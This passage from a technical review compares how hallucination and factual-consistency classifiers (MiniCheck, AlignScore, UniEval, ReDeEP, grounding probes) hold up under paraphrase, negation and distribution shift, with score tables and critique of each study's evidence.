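If the higher score passes the cut-off, an unsupported claim is falsely accepted. Ramprasad and Wallace report average changes in score but not how many verdicts changed, so their test doesn't give a rate of false acceptances. In their test, the neutral phrases raised scores by about as much as real corrections did, where people had fixed an error in a summary with as few changes as possible. For most of the classifiers, copying a random sentence from the source into the uncorrected summary also raised the score by about as much.

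The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to rate each summary. Its scores hardly changed when they added neutral phrases, and it consistently rated the corrected summaries higher. But it made more errors when they altered Wikipedia articles to state something false. It should have given the higher score to the claim that matched the altered article, yet in 3.1% of cases it scored the claim that was true in reality higher, although the article didn't support it. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher in only 0.2% of cases.

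The rate is low, but the weakness matters for biomedical text. A new experiment can contradict what a model learned in training, and a factuality classifier has to judge text against the reported experiment. Constrained decoding could produce a sentence that agrees with textbooks but not with the abstract. To reject it, the classifier would have to rely on the abstract over what it learned in training.

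### Rewording summaries of long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, mainly tested whether classifiers' scores are stable. They had GPT-4o edit human-written summaries in seven ways that were supposed to keep the meaning, then compared six classifiers' scores before and after the edits. The sources were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and sets of computer science papers, with average lengths of about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens.

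Many classifiers can't take in so much text at once. For each summary sentence s, a program therefore found the K most similar sentences in the source and cut out a passage p around each. The sentence's score was the best it got from any passage:

score(s) = max over k from 1 to K of M(s, pₖ)

Here M is the classifier's score, and a summary's score is the average over its sentences. On the legal summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 when each passage was a single sentence, but 0.64 when it included two more sentences on either side. Some low scores therefore come from missing context. BioNLI largely avoids this problem because its sources are single abstracts.

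To check the edits, Mujahid and colleagues used an NLI model to measure the share of edited sentences that contradicted the original summary. The table shows that share and the average scores of three classifiers on the legal summaries.

| Edit | Flagged as contradictory | MiniCheck | AlignScore | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
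| Simpler sentences | 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4% | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Shorter version | 0.7% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Synonyms | 1.3% | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Added sentence from the source | 3.0% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| "Logically equivalent" negation | 56.0% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

AlignScore's drop from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing is good evidence that it is unstable, because the NLI model found almost no contradictions in the paraphrases. MiniCheck and UniEval scores hardly changed after most of the edits, but nobody checked them against human judgments, so the table doesn't show that they were right. For example, MiniCheck gave the computer science summaries 0.32 both before and after paraphrasing, which is too low if those summaries are mostly faithful to their sources.

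Mujahid and colleagues conclude that even the steadier classifiers can't handle logical negation. Their evidence is weak, because many of the negated summaries probably don't mean the same as the originals. In their printed example, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited version says that they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". A good classifier should give the edited version a lower score.

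A rough calculation shows how much of the drop this could explain. If 56% of the negated legal sentences really contradict the original, and MiniCheck rejects all of those and treats the rest as before, its average should fall to about

0.84 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.37

Its actual score was 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.36 for UniEval, which scored 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues object that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the whole summary keeps its meaning. The NLI model may also overreact to "not". Only human readers could settle how many of the edits were faithful.

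Ramprasad and Wallace give a better example. One of their edits changed "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" into a sentence with two negations, in which the author did not realise that the test "was not on the day they thought". The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but Ramprasad and Wallace report that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores after edits of this kind. GPT-4 wrote these edits too, though, and people didn't check all of them.

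### Adding a single "not"

Adding a negation that changes a text's meaning is a different test, because the correct verdict should change too. For *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) took texts from three hallucination datasets and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each, to turn faithful texts into hallucinations and vice versa. They checked the results with three further runs of GPT-4o and kept the 1,950 of 6,257 texts that passed every check. They then read all of those themselves and revised the few that made no sense or were factually wrong.

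"Constrained Decoding as a Source of Hard Negatives for Factuality Classifiers" tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table covers the largest group of texts, which has 600 negatives and 600 faithful texts from the HaluEval dataset. The last two columns are for the texts with "not" added.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negatives rejected | Faithful texts accepted |
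|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.4% | 48.5% | 504 of 600 | 78 of 600 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 50.7% | 422 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 51.4% | 578 of 600 | 39 of 600 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.3% | 42.0% | 467 of 600 | 37 of 600 |

Mistral-7B rejected 96% of the negatives but accepted only 39 of the 600 faithful texts, so its high recall came from rejecting nearly everything that contained the added "not". Llama-3-8B rejected 70% of the negatives and failed to accept 69% of the faithful texts, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Even with four worked examples in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step, the models' accuracy on the negated texts was still between 46% and 54%.

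Some of these errors come from the labels. A source that contradicts a claim supports its negation, but if the source is silent, the negation is unsupported too. In the running example, the source gives no mechanism, so it supports neither "Compound K lowered the activity of enzyme M by blocking its active site" nor the claim that K did not lower it this way. Seo and colleagues told GPT-4o that the negated text had to agree with real-world facts, which is the truth standard. A classifier that judges strictly by the source would be right to reject some of the texts they count as faithful.

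A classifier that tends to reject negated sentences would do better on BioNLI's constrained negatives that contain "not", but worse on real conclusions that contain it, such as the conclusion that the proton gradient probably does not drive uracil export. Only the error rate on supported sentences would reveal this tendency.

### Detectors outside their training data

Some detectors use the internal states of the language model that wrote the text to find signs that the model ignored the source, rather than comparing the text with the source directly. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* examined several of these on RAGTruth, a dataset of human-labelled responses to three kinds of task. The results are in AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen hallucinated response than to a randomly chosen faithful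 one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

One leading detector, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 on responses by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Within individual tasks, it scored only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions of structured data. The overall score could be higher than all three because about 86% of the data descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with around half of the other responses. A detector can therefore do well overall by recognising the task. A rule that flagged every data description and nothing else scored 0.71.

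Detectors trained on RAGTruth failed on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The score of a simple linear classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and that of a more complex method called SAPLMA fell from 0.75 to 0.55. These results show that a detector can score well on a mixed benchmark without having learned much about whether the source supports a claim. They don't carry over directly to classifiers such as FaithLens, which read only text.

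### Reading another model's hidden states

In October 2026, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, presented a detector that reads internal states without needing access to the model that wrote the text. A second language model, the observer, reads the source, question and response but writes nothing. A program averages the numbers in one of the observer's middle layers over all the response tokens to get a vector h, and a trained linear formula turns it into a probability:

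P(unsupported) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b are trained on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. With four different observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC on 2,700 other RAGTruth responses was between 0.879 and 0.894. MiniCheck scored 0.663 on the same responses. When Rathmayr and colleagues prompted the observers to judge whether anything in the response was unsupported, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728.

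The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples in the benchmark's own style and the prompt included none, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models contain more information about errors than their answers reveal. Rathmayr and colleagues also tried probes trained on whether answers to general questions were correct, without any source. Those scored between 0.642 and 0.723, no better than the best prompted observer. These probes differed from the main ones in other ways too, but having the right training data seems to account for much of the main probes' advantage. The comparison also used only one prompt wording, so a better one might narrow the gap.

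The probe also did well within each task, so recognising the task can't explain the result. Its scores were 0.861 to 0.880 on data descriptions, 0.858 to 0.870 on question answering and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. On HaluEval, without further training, it did about as well on question answering (0.837 to 0.943), but its scores were lower on dialogue (0.682 to 0.804) and summaries (0.643 to 0.704).

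BioNLI's conclusions are more like summaries than answers, so the probe's weakest results are the most relevant here. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test the probe on biomedical text or constrained negatives. But it needs only the finished text and an observer, so someone could run it on BioNLI's sentences without the model that wrote them.
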